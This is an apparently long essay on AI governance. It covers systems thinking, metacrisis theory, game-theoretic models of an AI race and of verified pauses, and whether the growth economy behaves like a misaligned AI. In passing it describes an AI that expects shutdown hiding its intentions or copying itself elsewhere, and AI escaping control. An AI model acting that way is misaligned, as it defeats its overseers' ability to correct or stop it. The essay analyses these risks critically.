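In *Magical systems thinking* (Works in Progress, 2025), Ed Bradon argues that systems thinking as a whole breeds false confidence. Forrester did well with a General Electric refrigerator factory, where management controlled the four-part supply chain. He evened out its swings between shortage and glut by basing production on longer-term sales and speeding up the flow of information. When he modelled the whole world, most of his scenarios showed living standards starting an irreversible decline by 2025, which did not happen. Bradon thinks the factory is about as complicated as a system can be before this kind of analysis becomes a liability. In societies and governments, people pursue their own plans and frustrate the analyst's.

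Bradon's alternative comes from John Gall, an American paediatrician who published the book *Systemantics* in 1975. According to "Gall's law", every complex system that works grew out of a simple system that worked, and a complex system designed from scratch never works and can't be patched. Estonia, for example, started with electronic identity cards for signing documents and filing taxes, then added voting, police services and prescriptions. Bradon expects people to be tempted to believe that AI will let them solve system design once and for all, and he recommends humility and starting with a simple system that works.

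Systems thinkers have studied how systems fight back, so the essay's subtitle is wrong to say that systems thinking fails because it ignores this. *System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001) opens with policy resistance and presents system dynamics as a way to understand it. Its examples include smokers who take longer drags on low-tar cigarettes, new roads that add to traffic, and a fishery off North America that collapsed despite quotas and a 200-mile limit. Meadows devoted much of a chapter to the subject, and Forrester was known for calling complex systems counterintuitive. One of Forrester's former students, replying to Works in Progress, recalled that he never taught people to believe a model's precise output.

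The reply answers only part of the objection, because we can know that a system will resist without knowing how. In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that Forrester developed from the refrigerator case, players run a simple supply chain. The rules take 15 minutes to learn, but Sterman reports that players' costs average ten times the optimum. AI governance involves far more actors, many of whom are looking for ways around the rules, so any detailed prediction of how they will react deserves little trust.

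Bradon's evidence has weaknesses too. He chose his successes after the fact, and some of them were large. The American programme to build intercontinental missiles cost more than $100 billion in today's money, and Operation Warp Speed, which paid for Covid-19 vaccines, had $18 billion. They shared a short chain of command outside the usual bureaucracy. One of his failures also counts against Gall's law. HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, broke down at its launch in October 2013, but engineers had it working for most users within about two months.

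*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is similarly modest, advising against seeking absolute control over all AI development and settling for "a modicum of order". Shared incident alerts between a few companies would be a small system of the kind Bradon recommends. If the signatories of the Paris Call exchange these alerts, and other companies join because they find them useful, the Call could achieve more than its wording suggests.

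Starting small works best when failures are frequent, visible and survivable, because people can learn from each one. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) lists cascading effects and tail risks (rare but extreme outcomes) among the traits that AI increasingly shares with other complex systems, and a small pilot is unlikely to reveal either. Small systems also take time to grow. Estonia took more than twenty years to get from digital signatures to online divorce. A regulator who expects AI to change greatly within two or three years may have to build some large protections without first testing them on a small scale.

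## Metacrisis: competition as the common cause of global risks

Competition causes several of the traps in AI governance, such as safety standards that slip because a rival has lower ones. The social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger thinks it causes most other global dangers too. In his version of metacrisis theory, AI risk, war and ecological damage share a few underlying causes, and tackling the dangers one at a time only postpones them.

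### Polycrisis and metacrisis

In current use, a polycrisis is a set of crises in several systems that are so entangled that together they do more harm than they would separately (*Hosting is not capturing*, 2026). In 2022, for example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised grain and fuel prices, which pushed some indebted governments closer to default. The paper traces the word to a 1999 book by Morin and Kern.

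The term "metacrisis" adds a claim about causes. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* uses it for both the world's interconnected problems and the common dynamics that produce them. Life Itself's *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis* compares the polycrisis to a set of symptoms and the metacrisis to the illness. Ending one crisis relieves the others if they only interact, but a shared cause will go on producing new ones.

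The idea is slightly older than *The Limits to Growth*. In 1970 a founding document of the Club of Rome described a "meta-system of problems" that nobody could solve piece by piece. In *Metacrisis*, a history of the term, Jonah Wilberg finds the first use of "metacrisis" in this global sense in a 2011 paper by David Lane and Sander van der Leeuw, who blamed the financial, energy and climate crises on the way society organises innovation. Two groups separately took up the word in about 2015. One drew on the philosophers Ken Wilber and Roy Bhaskar and wanted to add culture and psychology to the study of global crises. The other, the theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst, wrote of a "meta-crisis of liberalism".

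Writers disagree about the underlying cause of the metacrisis. Life Itself blames the modern worldview, and others blame a loss of meaning or a failure of education. Schmachtenberger accepts that culture matters but puts more weight on incentives. For instance, an AI company with a wise and careful culture would probably lose customers to a careless company that released its models sooner.

### Rivalry, unpriced harm and stronger technology

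Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a short statement of Schmachtenberger's view, traces all human-made catastrophic risks to two "generator functions". One is win-lose competition combined with exponentially growing technology, so that each round of competition can do more damage than the last. The other is the replacement of natural systems, which repair themselves, with built ones that don't. Industry depletes stocks of resources and builds up stocks of waste, with no balancing loop to stop either.

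Harm that companies don't pay for connects the two. A company that leaves others to pay for its pollution has lower costs than a clean competitor and can drive it out of business. In a 2022 interview for Neurohacker Collective's *Homegrown Humans*, Schmachtenberger gives the example of leaded petrol. Companies added lead to stop engines knocking, and it poisoned people for decades before governments banned it. He thinks AI could do irreversible harm much faster, so governments worldwide would have to regulate it before release.

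In the same interview he puts the true cost of a barrel of oil at between $10,000 and $1 million. This seems far too high. Burning a barrel releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the damage is $190 a tonne, or about $80 a barrel. Spills and other pollution add to this, but hardly a hundred times as much. His argument about competition doesn't depend on the larger figure, because an unpaid cost of $80 a barrel already gives oil a large advantage over cleaner fuels.

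### A race with two players

In a multipolar trap, competitors each do what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the term in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The simplest version has two players, such as countries A and B, which must each decide whether to pause the development of very powerful AI or race ahead. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

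| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Racing does not always leave competitors worse off than if they had all held back. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. Two players who always choose safe development can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe development would expect 68 each if there were no risk, but they lose everything with probability p, so their average is 68(1 − p). This is lower than 59 only when p is above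 about 13 percent. A government that thinks the risk is smaller than that has no dilemma, because it prefers a race to a mutual pause.

Some governments may also care mainly about their position relative to a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Under this definition, a country that pauses on its own always becomes less secure. The danger of being dominated also feels immediate, unlike the future danger of losing control of AI.

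### What lets both sides stop

Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose A and B have agreed to pause, and each has a probability q of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing too. A cheater gets 5 if it escapes notice and 1 if it doesn't, or 5 − 4q on average. Honest pausing yields 3, so cheating is worthwhile only if q is below one half.

Catching a cheater in time becomes harder as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have far more chips to use. The leader therefore has to monitor more closely,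 but neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start.

These figures are illustrative, but they are a problem for *Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last almost twice as long as even the cheaper monitoring allows. A limit on new chips would presumably help, since the growing stock of computing power shortens the time to respond.

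Players can also punish cheating if they expect to meet again. Suppose the game in the table continues to another round with probability d, and anyone who cheats faces a race in every later round. Pausing throughout then yields 3/(1 − d) on average, while cheating yields 5 + d/(1 − d). Pausing is at least as good as cheating when d is one half or more. The threat of punishment helps with trade and pollution, where countries deal with each other for decades. It helps much less if a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate forever, because that government expects no later round in which it could be punished.

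Fear of losing everything can remove the dilemma. Suppose any race, whether one country joins it or both, has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs each country 20. Otherwise the payoffs are as before. Racing alone now pays 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 20 = 1.25, and the full table becomes:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −3, 1.25 |
| A races | 1.25, −3 | −2.15, −2.15 |

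Each country now prefers to pause if the other pauses, but still prefers to race if the other races. The main obstacle is a lack of trust, and reassurance might be enough to overcome it. If a second racer adds its own 15 percent chance of disaster, the total risk rises to about 28 percent. The payoff from joining the race is then about −4.8 instead of −3, so a country should pause even if its rival doesn't.

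In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use the same 15 percent in a more detailed model and find four possible situations: both countries pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the follower tries to overtake it. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level and think a disaster would be less bad than defeat. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes American opinion polls and open letters from experts, which are weak evidence of what the two countries' leaders believe.

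### The third attractor

In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends to move toward. Schmachtenberger thinks the world is heading for one of two bad attractors. If power stays spread among rival countries and companies, multipolar traps lead to catastrophe. Each side builds AI weapons because the others might, and nobody stops polluting alone because they would fall behind their rivals. Preventing this takes an authority strong enough to deter everyone, but such an authority could become a dictatorship. Even if its founders meant well, it would attract people who want power, and one of them would eventually control it.

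His "third attractor" is a civilization that avoids both outcomes. It could stop dangerous races, but no person or group could capture the means of stopping them. Schmachtenberger says more about the conditions for such a system than about its design. He compares the global oversight he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but says nobody has yet proposed a form of government that people would trust with so much power. He would rather steer existing institutions in this direction than design a perfect system, because imposing one could take a lot of violence.

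The most concrete proposals concern digital democracy, and Taiwan is the usual model. In *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology calls Taiwan the best living example of how to upgrade a democracy. From 2015 its government used Pol.is, an online tool on which people post short statements and vote on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which makes quarrels less likely. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that appeal to several groups. In the best-known case, a Pol.is discussion helped the government decide how to regulate Uber.

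The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, works on similar tools. CIP (2026) describes tests of liquid democracy as a way to build recommender systems that better reflect users' values. In liquid democracy, people can vote on a question themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust. The nonprofit also supports Pol.is and the Consilience Project.

*Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine* (Graham), an interview with Taiwan's first digital minister, lists the rise in trust in the government from single digits to 70 percent among Tang's achievements. Digital tools may have helped, but Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the first years of Covid-19 unusually well. Taiwan's example also doesn't address the hardest part of the problem, which is that the countries in an AI race, unlike Taiwan's citizens, don't share a government that can carry out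 what they agree on.

### What metacrisis theory adds to AI governance

Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, compares Schmachtenberger's main claims with existing research on governing AI.

| Claim | Does AI governance research already have it? |
|---|---|
| The world faces several catastrophic threats | Yes |
| Bad incentives and races help to cause them | Yes |
| AI is an especially serious threat and worsens the others | Yes |
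| Civilization as a whole is misaligned with human values | Mostly no |
| The world needs a third attractor | Partly |

The overlap is unsurprising, since both fields borrowed from Alexander and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Metacrisis writing mainly adds the idea that civilization is misaligned, whereas AI governance researchers, according to Wilberg, tend to treat modern history as progress. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) argues that people often harm whatever their measure of progress leaves out. If so, an AI that faithfully serves today's institutions could still make the world worse. Wilberg thinks this is a reason to intervene more in markets and to build AI that serves people's deeper values.

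He also thinks AI governance focuses too much on preventing an uncoordinated catastrophe and should give equal attention to preventing authoritarian control. This is good advice, but not entirely new. In April 2025 the research group Forethought published a long report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, and one of the aims of *Plan A* is to prevent such a concentration of power.

Wilberg criticizes Alexander's essay most sharply. The essay gives 14 examples of "Moloch", its name for the force behind multipolar traps, but Wilberg finds no single dynamic that they all share. He sees three: incentives that reward harm, races, and selection, in which those who sacrifice other values outlast those who don't. These can occur together but may need different remedies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle such situations, similarly sorts AI dangers into several games.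 Races to build more capable AI resemble a prisoner's dilemma, while getting everyone to adopt safe practices depends more on trust.

### The race in 2026

Some people inside the AI companies describe a race. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Solnit, 2026, *Yes They Want to Kill Us*). It is harder to tell whether governments are also in a race.

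President Trump's remarks fit the idea fairly well. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. About two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any form of robust regulation. A leader in a prisoner's dilemma would talk like this, but so would one who wanted to pause and didn't trust China, or one who simply disliked regulation.

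China's behaviour fits the race claim less well, because a country in a prisoner's dilemma should not restrain itself while its rival refuses to. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But only rules that held back China's own companies would be good evidence against the race claim. China has not yet shown that its rules will do this, and many of them mainly strengthen the state's control over information.

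Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Disclosure and checks are useful in a race because they make cheating easier to detect. But *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that few countries take part in joint assessments of the most serious AI risks, and that a gap in one country's rules can endanger all the others. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law. This could reflect competitive pressure, since a country that regulates alone bears the burden alone, but governments delay bills for many other reasons.

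A better test would be an offer of a mutual pause with thorough inspections. A government that wanted to stop but feared cheating by the other side would have reason to accept, while one that preferred to race would refuse. Neither the United States nor China has made such an offer, so the events of 2026 don't show which kind of game they are playing.

### Is there really a common cause?

Competition clearly contributes to AI risk, war and pollution. Metacrisis theory also claims that competition is their main common cause, and that these dangers will persist until the way we compete changes. If superpower rivalry were the shared cause, a decline in rivalry should have reduced several dangers together. As the Cold War ended and in the decades since, the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, while annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil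 fuels rose by roughly 80 percent.

Economic competition may have grown as military competition declined, as a defender could argue, but then "competition" covers two different things, and a treaty that restrains armies will not restrain oil companies. Globaia's *Anthropocene traps*, a more detailed attempt to connect global problems, lists 14 traps that begin with useful innovations and classifies 93 percent of the interactions between pairs of them as amplifying. This supports the idea of a polycrisis, in which problems make each other worse, rather than the idea that they have a single cause.

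Schmachtenberger also appeals to history in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, where he says that civilizations seem to have life cycles and that today's is the first whose breakdown would be global. Critics reply that many of the usual examples, such as the Ottoman Empire, were states that rivals or rebels replaced. Most of their people and cities survived, so these cases are weak evidence that a civilization tends to destroy itself.

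The theory is also hard to refute. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* accepts that people may slow the risks one at a time, but calls catastrophe inevitable as long as the generator functions remain, so every success counts only as a delay. Any constant yearly risk does eventually lead to catastrophe, but the date matters a great deal. At 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 69 years, and at 0.1 percent it takes almost 700. If separate efforts keep reducing the yearly risk, catastrophe may never come. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 20 years, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is only about 25 percent.

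Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, have debated such points with defenders of the theory. One defender replied that critics rely too much on what studies can measure, and that lived experience is evidence too. He also questioned their confidence that game theory describes human behaviour. That objection weakens Schmachtenberger's version of the theory as much as it weakens the criticism, because his argument depends on game theory. Another participant thought a single remedy for many problems was less likely to exist than several specialised ones.

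### Ozone and smallpox

The hole in the ozone layer is a good counterexample. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it is slowly recovering. They did this without ending competition in general. The treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join, which made joining the better choice.

Smallpox is a different kind of case because the disease arose naturally. But during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated it by 1980, which shows that rivals can cooperate.

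Defenders of metacrisis theory expect a problem solved in one place to return in another. NonZeroSumJames, in *WHAT IS THE META-CRISIS?*, mentions Schmachtenberger's example of a region that stops elephant poaching, after which the poachers move on to more endangered species. The ozone and smallpox cases both offer some support. Companies replaced the banned chemicals with others that spared the ozone layer but were powerful greenhouse gases. The Soviet Union, after helping to eradicate smallpox, produced the virus as a weapon. In 2016, however, countries agreed to amend the same treaty to cut the replacement chemicals too. New problems did follow the old ones, but people could deal with at least some of them separately.

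### Too slow for AI

Even if competition is the common cause of global risks, redesigning civilization to address it may take too long. Critics compare this approach to prescribing a low-fat diet during a heart attack. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *Plan A*, sees a 50% chance that AI will fully automate its own research by the end of 2028. After more than ten years of work on digital democracy, Taiwan still uses it alongside ordinary politics.

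Defenders reply that powerful AI may arrive later than its developers expect, that culture sometimes changes very quickly, and that AI itself could speed up cultural change. The first reply is a good reason for some people to work on slow reforms, since nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. The other two are weaker, because fast cultural change can go in any direction and AI that spreads good ideas faster will also spread bad ones faster.

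Most defenders in the exchange with effective altruists asked for less than their theory seems to require. The one who made the fullest case rated the metacrisis ten out of ten for scale but only two out of ten for how easily people could make progress on it, and wanted only some researchers to study it while others continued with AI safety. The objection about speed is much weaker against that proposal. *Plan A* addresses the race directly by proposing to replace it with about a decade of slower, more open development. If that worked, it would also give slower reforms more time.

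## The growth economy as an unaligned optimizer

Daniel Schmachtenberger blames competition for most global dangers. Nate Hagens starts from energy and explains how billions of people pursuing ordinary goals together form what he calls the superorganism. Several writers think the growth economy already behaves like a misaligned AI.

### How the superorganism works

*Economics for the future* (Hagens, 2020) begins with surplus. About 11,000 years ago, farming gave some groups more food than they needed, which allowed specialised jobs and hierarchies to develop. Fossil fuels later made this surplus far larger. A barrel of oil can do about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of work and a labourer about 0.6 a day, so a barrel equals some 11 years of labour, or 4.5 years after adjusting for the fact that people use energy more efficiently. By this reckoning, the fossil fuels burned worldwide in 2018 did the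 work of 500 billion people.

Profit-seeking turns this energy into growth. Milking a cow by hand takes 120 hours a year. Full automation cuts that to 12 hours and uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and Hagens estimates that it raises revenue from $5 to $25 per hour of work. The farmer automates to earn more, and electricity use rises as a side effect. Hagens compares the resulting growth to a flock of starlings, whose shape emerges from a few simple rules that each bird follows.

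Debt speeds the process up. Banks create money when they lend it, and borrowers spend it on things that take energy to make. An oil company with cheap credit can drill expensive wells now, which makes the later decline in output steeper. Hagens also argues that banks create the loan but not the interest on it, so the economy has to grow for borrowers to repay.

The last part of the argument is that whole economies now pursue gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal in itself, although economists adopted it in the 1930s to track economic activity. Hagens insists that no billionaire, politician or secret cabal is in charge of this.

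The claim about interest is the weakest part of the argument. If a bank lends $100 and collects $5 in interest, it can spend the $5 on wages and dividends, and the borrower can earn it back. Tim Jackson and Peter Victor, economists who favour an end to growth, built a model in 2015 in which an economy with interest-bearing debt stays the same size. The claim that nobody chose growth is also not quite true, since the member countries of the OECD adopted a joint target in 1961 of 50 percent growth over the decade. Governments could choose a different target, though a government that did so alone might lose an election or fall behind a rival.

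### An economy that resembles an AI

In the 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Markets have a version of this ability because the prospect of profit leads some people to look for new ways to make money and others to exploit the best ones. He concluded that companies and states together already form a "general autonomous super intelligence" that runs on people instead of computer chips.

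He thinks its goals are far too narrow. For example, a hunger agency judged by how many people it feeds can succeed while its fertiliser kills life in the sea. A country's GDP can rise through war and addiction. An AI that reached its goals in this way would count as misaligned.

Hagens treats growth as the system's basic drive, while Schmachtenberger calls it a side effect of each person, company or country wanting more security or status than its rivals. They also seem to disagree about how intelligent the system is, since Hagens's 2020 paper calls the superorganism mindless and compares it to an amoeba.

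Schmachtenberger mainly claims that AI accelerates every other danger, because people can use it to improve almost any other technology and pursue almost any goal. He counts an AI with its own goals as a separate risk. He also argues that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI inside competing companies or states, because their goals will shape what they build. That seems too strong. Profit-seeking companies build very safe airliners, because crashes drive customers away and regulators can ground their planes. His argument is stronger for harms to people who can't punish the company.

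Others had made the comparison earlier, mostly about companies. Elon Musk once imagined an AI told to pick strawberries that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang replied that companies bent on growth already behave this way. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his line that technology executives had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". The blogger Boucher connects the essay with the novelist Charles Stross's description of corporations as AIs in slow motion.

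Chiang used the comparison to cast doubt on fears of superintelligence, which he thought came from executives projecting their own habits onto machines. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answers that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. Companies and dangerous AI could both exist, and knowing where a fear comes from does little to show whether it is justified. If anything, governments' trouble controlling companies is a reason to expect trouble with AI.

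### Why a company is not a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky examined the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a note for the website Arbital. A company can far outperform any individual at work that divides into many parts. Boeing's engineers together design a much better airliner than the best of them could alone. But before computers mastered the board game Go, a company could play it little better than its strongest player could. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet.

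Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, makes a similar point about ideas in *Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* (2018). A thousand employees are more likely to produce a brilliant idea than one is, but the idea still has to come from a human mind, and colleagues have to recognise that it is good. Adding employees doesn't make anyone think faster.

These limits make companies easier to control. Courts, rivals and journalists can usually understand what a company is doing, and its employees can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. A superintelligent AI might be impossible to understand and would need no employees.

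The objection has less force against Hagens, because his superorganism does harm without being clever. Growth that outpaces people's efforts to correct it is enough to warm the climate. That makes the superorganism a case of overshoot, and comparing it to superintelligence adds little.

### What does the economy maximize?

Whether the economy is an optimizer depends on the definition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through options for those that score well on a goal represented inside the system. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses a broader definition that includes any system, such as a growing tree, that moves toward a small set of states from many starting points and keeps doing so after disturbances.

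The world economy fits Flint's definition fairly well. It shrank in 2009 and 2020, and both times growth resumed within about a year. It doesn't fit the narrower definition, because no part of it compares possible futures for the whole economy.

It is also hard to say what the economy would be maximizing. Total output is a poor candidate, because people often give up output for other things. The average German worker's hours fell from about 2,400 a year in 1950 to fewer than 1,400 now, and voters in rich countries restrict immigration that would raise GDP. Energy use is also a poor candidate, because oil-exporting countries cut production to raise prices and Germany closed working nuclear plants.

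Companies try to maximize profit, but competition reduces their combined profit. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and its price is $100 minus $1 for every unit sold. A monopolist would sell 50 units at $50 and earn $2,500. If ten companies each choose the output that is best for themselves, they sell about 91 units at $9 and earn about $830 between them. Buyers get most of the benefit. If each unit pollutes, competition nearly doubles the pollution.

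In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that an ideal competitive market reaches the same result as a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with weights that depend on wealth. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, a person with ten times the wealth counts ten times as much. Animals and people not yet born have nothing to trade, so they count only as far as living people care about them. Real markets also leave out harms that have no price. This account describes the economy's misalignment better than "it maximizes growth" does, and it suggests familiar remedies, such as redistribution and taxes on pollution.

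The biggest difference between the economy and the AI that safety researchers fear is in planning. An AI that expected people to shut it down could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. Hagens says the superorganism cannot plan, but its parts can. For example, Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately in the 1970s and 1980s while the company publicly cast doubt on it. Reformers therefore face determined opponents inside the economy, but the economy as a whole does not plan against them.

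### Growth, welfare and emissions

Decades of growth have not left most people worse off, which is evidence that the economy is not badly misaligned with human welfare. By the World Bank's current measure, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from about 43 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2025. Over roughly the same period, deaths of children under five fell from 93 to 37 per 1,000 births. Medicine and public health account for much of this progress, but growth helped to pay for them.

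Hagens replies that using more energy stops making people happier once they have met their basic needs. Americans use about 20 times as much energy per person as Filipinos, yet the same share of people in each country say they are very happy. Other surveys do find a gap, though it is small given the difference in energy use. When people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Americans average about 6.7 and Filipinos about 6.1.

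The more important dispute is whether the economy can keep growing without a matching rise in energy use and emissions, which economists call decoupling. Decoupling is relative if energy use grows more slowly than GDP, and absolute if energy use falls while GDP grows. Hagens thinks that absolute decoupling from energy is impossible and that relative decoupling will stay minor as long as growth is the goal. He cites a 99.4 percent correlation between world energy use and GDP from 1965 to 2012.

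That correlation proves very little, because almost any two quantities that rise steadily are highly correlated. If GDP grew by 3 percent a year and energy use by 2 percent over those 47 years, the correlation would be about 99.8 percent, even though energy use per dollar would have fallen by more than a third. In Hagens's own figures, energy use per dollar fell from 11 to 8 megajoules, or 27 percent.

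Carbon emissions have decoupled from economic growth more than energy use has. Hagens acknowledges that more than 20 countries have cut emissions while growing, but objects that they moved their dirtiest industries abroad. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel's *Is green growth happening?* (2023) addresses this objection by counting the emissions from everything a country consumes, including its imports. By this measure, 11 of 36 high-income countries reduced their emissions between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew, so their cuts were not just the result of moving industry abroad.

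Vogel and Hickel, who are critics of growth, also found that at the rates these 11 countries achieved, they would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 percent, which supports Hagens. Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies and similarly found that relative decoupling is common for materials and emissions but absolute decoupling is rare. Materials look worse than carbon. According to Hagens, world extraction grew 3.2-fold between 1970 and 2010, while the economy grew 3.4-fold.

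Hagens also argued in 2020 that renewable energy only adds to fossil fuels. That is becoming less true of electricity. The energy think tank Ember reported that solar and wind power grew by more than world electricity demand in the first half of 2025. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record that year. The evidence refutes the claim that economic growth can't decouple from emissions, but it doesn't show that the two will decouple quickly enough.

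### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to make the economy grow much faster. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in about 2027. He thinks AI this capable could be one or two years away. The dangers he lists include AI that escapes control, misuse by terrorists or dictators, and mass unemployment.

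Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, replied within days. He found the essay useful but thought it left out the larger problem, which he calls societal alignment. He argues that most harm in modern life comes from bad incentives and captured institutions, not from a lack of intelligence, so people should ask who deploys AI, under what liability rules, and what happens to the deployers when it fails. He quotes Dennis Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, as saying that tools amplify the priorities of whoever holds them and don't change goals. If the priorities are production and competitive advantage, AI will bring the world to its limits faster.

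Hagens is right that the essay neglects the physical side, since it mentions the water use of data centres only to dismiss it as a problem. He is less fair about its treatment of institutions. Amodei warns that AI spending ties the interests of technology companies to those of the government, and says the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny. He also describes a "trap" in which AI is so valuable that it is very hard for civilization to restrain it, which is close to Hagens's view. They differ more on the remedy. Hagens wants something like nuclear treaties, while Amodei thinks stopping or substantially slowing AI is untenable and would rather deny chips to autocracies so that democracies have a few years to proceed more carefully.

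Hagens also says that Amodei assumes growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, and asks whether this is physically possible. Amodei writes only that such growth "may be possible". He sees it as a source of danger as well as wealth, because it could concentrate fortunes on a scale that would break society.

Hagens's 2020 paper gives a rule for testing the physical claim. Under this rule, energy use rises with GDP to the power of three-quarters, so doubling GDP takes about 68 percent more energy.

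| GDP growth per year | GDP doubles in | Energy use doubles in | Energy use after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 31 years | 1.2 times today's |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 9.7 years | 2.0 times today's |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 5.1 years | 3.9 times today's |

In the spoken version of his reply, Hagens mentions a doubling every five to ten years even with efficiency gains, which matches the energy column. The last doubling of world energy use took about four decades, so a decade of 10 percent growth would require energy use to expand about four times as fast. That would be extremely difficult but physically possible. The growth might also use less energy than the rule implies if much of it came from medicine and software.

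Growth at this pace couldn't last for generations, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Under the rule, after about 63 years of 10 percent growth, or 33 years of 20 percent, this heat would warm the planet about as much as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Using sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway would not add to this warming. So Hagens is right if Amodei means permanent growth at these rates, and probably wrong if he means ten years of it.

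### Does growth policy drive the AI race?

Steady-state economists want population and consumption to stay roughly constant, within what the planet can sustain. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Dave Rollo, a policy specialist at the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, calls the risk from AI the "apex of growth mania". He argues that treating growth as an end in itself rewards recklessness, and that companies are racing to build human-level AI largely because they expect enormous returns from replacing workers. Rollo also sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which has passed a resolution for a moratorium on such AI.

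Hagens also thinks that heavily indebted states are betting on AI because they have no other way to outgrow their debts, though he acknowledges that this is partly speculation. Faster growth would make their debts much smaller relative to GDP. A government that borrows 6 percent of GDP every year ends up with debts of about 126 percent of GDP if the economy grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation, but only 56 percent if it grows by 12 percent. However, a government can benefit from faster growth without having chosen its AI policy for that reason.

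Growth policy probably makes governments slower to regulate AI, but it is less likely that the AI race would end without that policy. Rollo names the arms race between countries as another cause, and the Soviet Union and the United States didn't need a growth target to build nuclear weapons. A company in an economy of constant size could still profit by replacing its workers with AI and taking customers from its rivals. Competition might even become fiercer, because one company could gain only at another's expense. A steady-state economy's limits on energy and materials would restrain AI more reliably, because they would also limit data centres.

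### Gradual disempowerment

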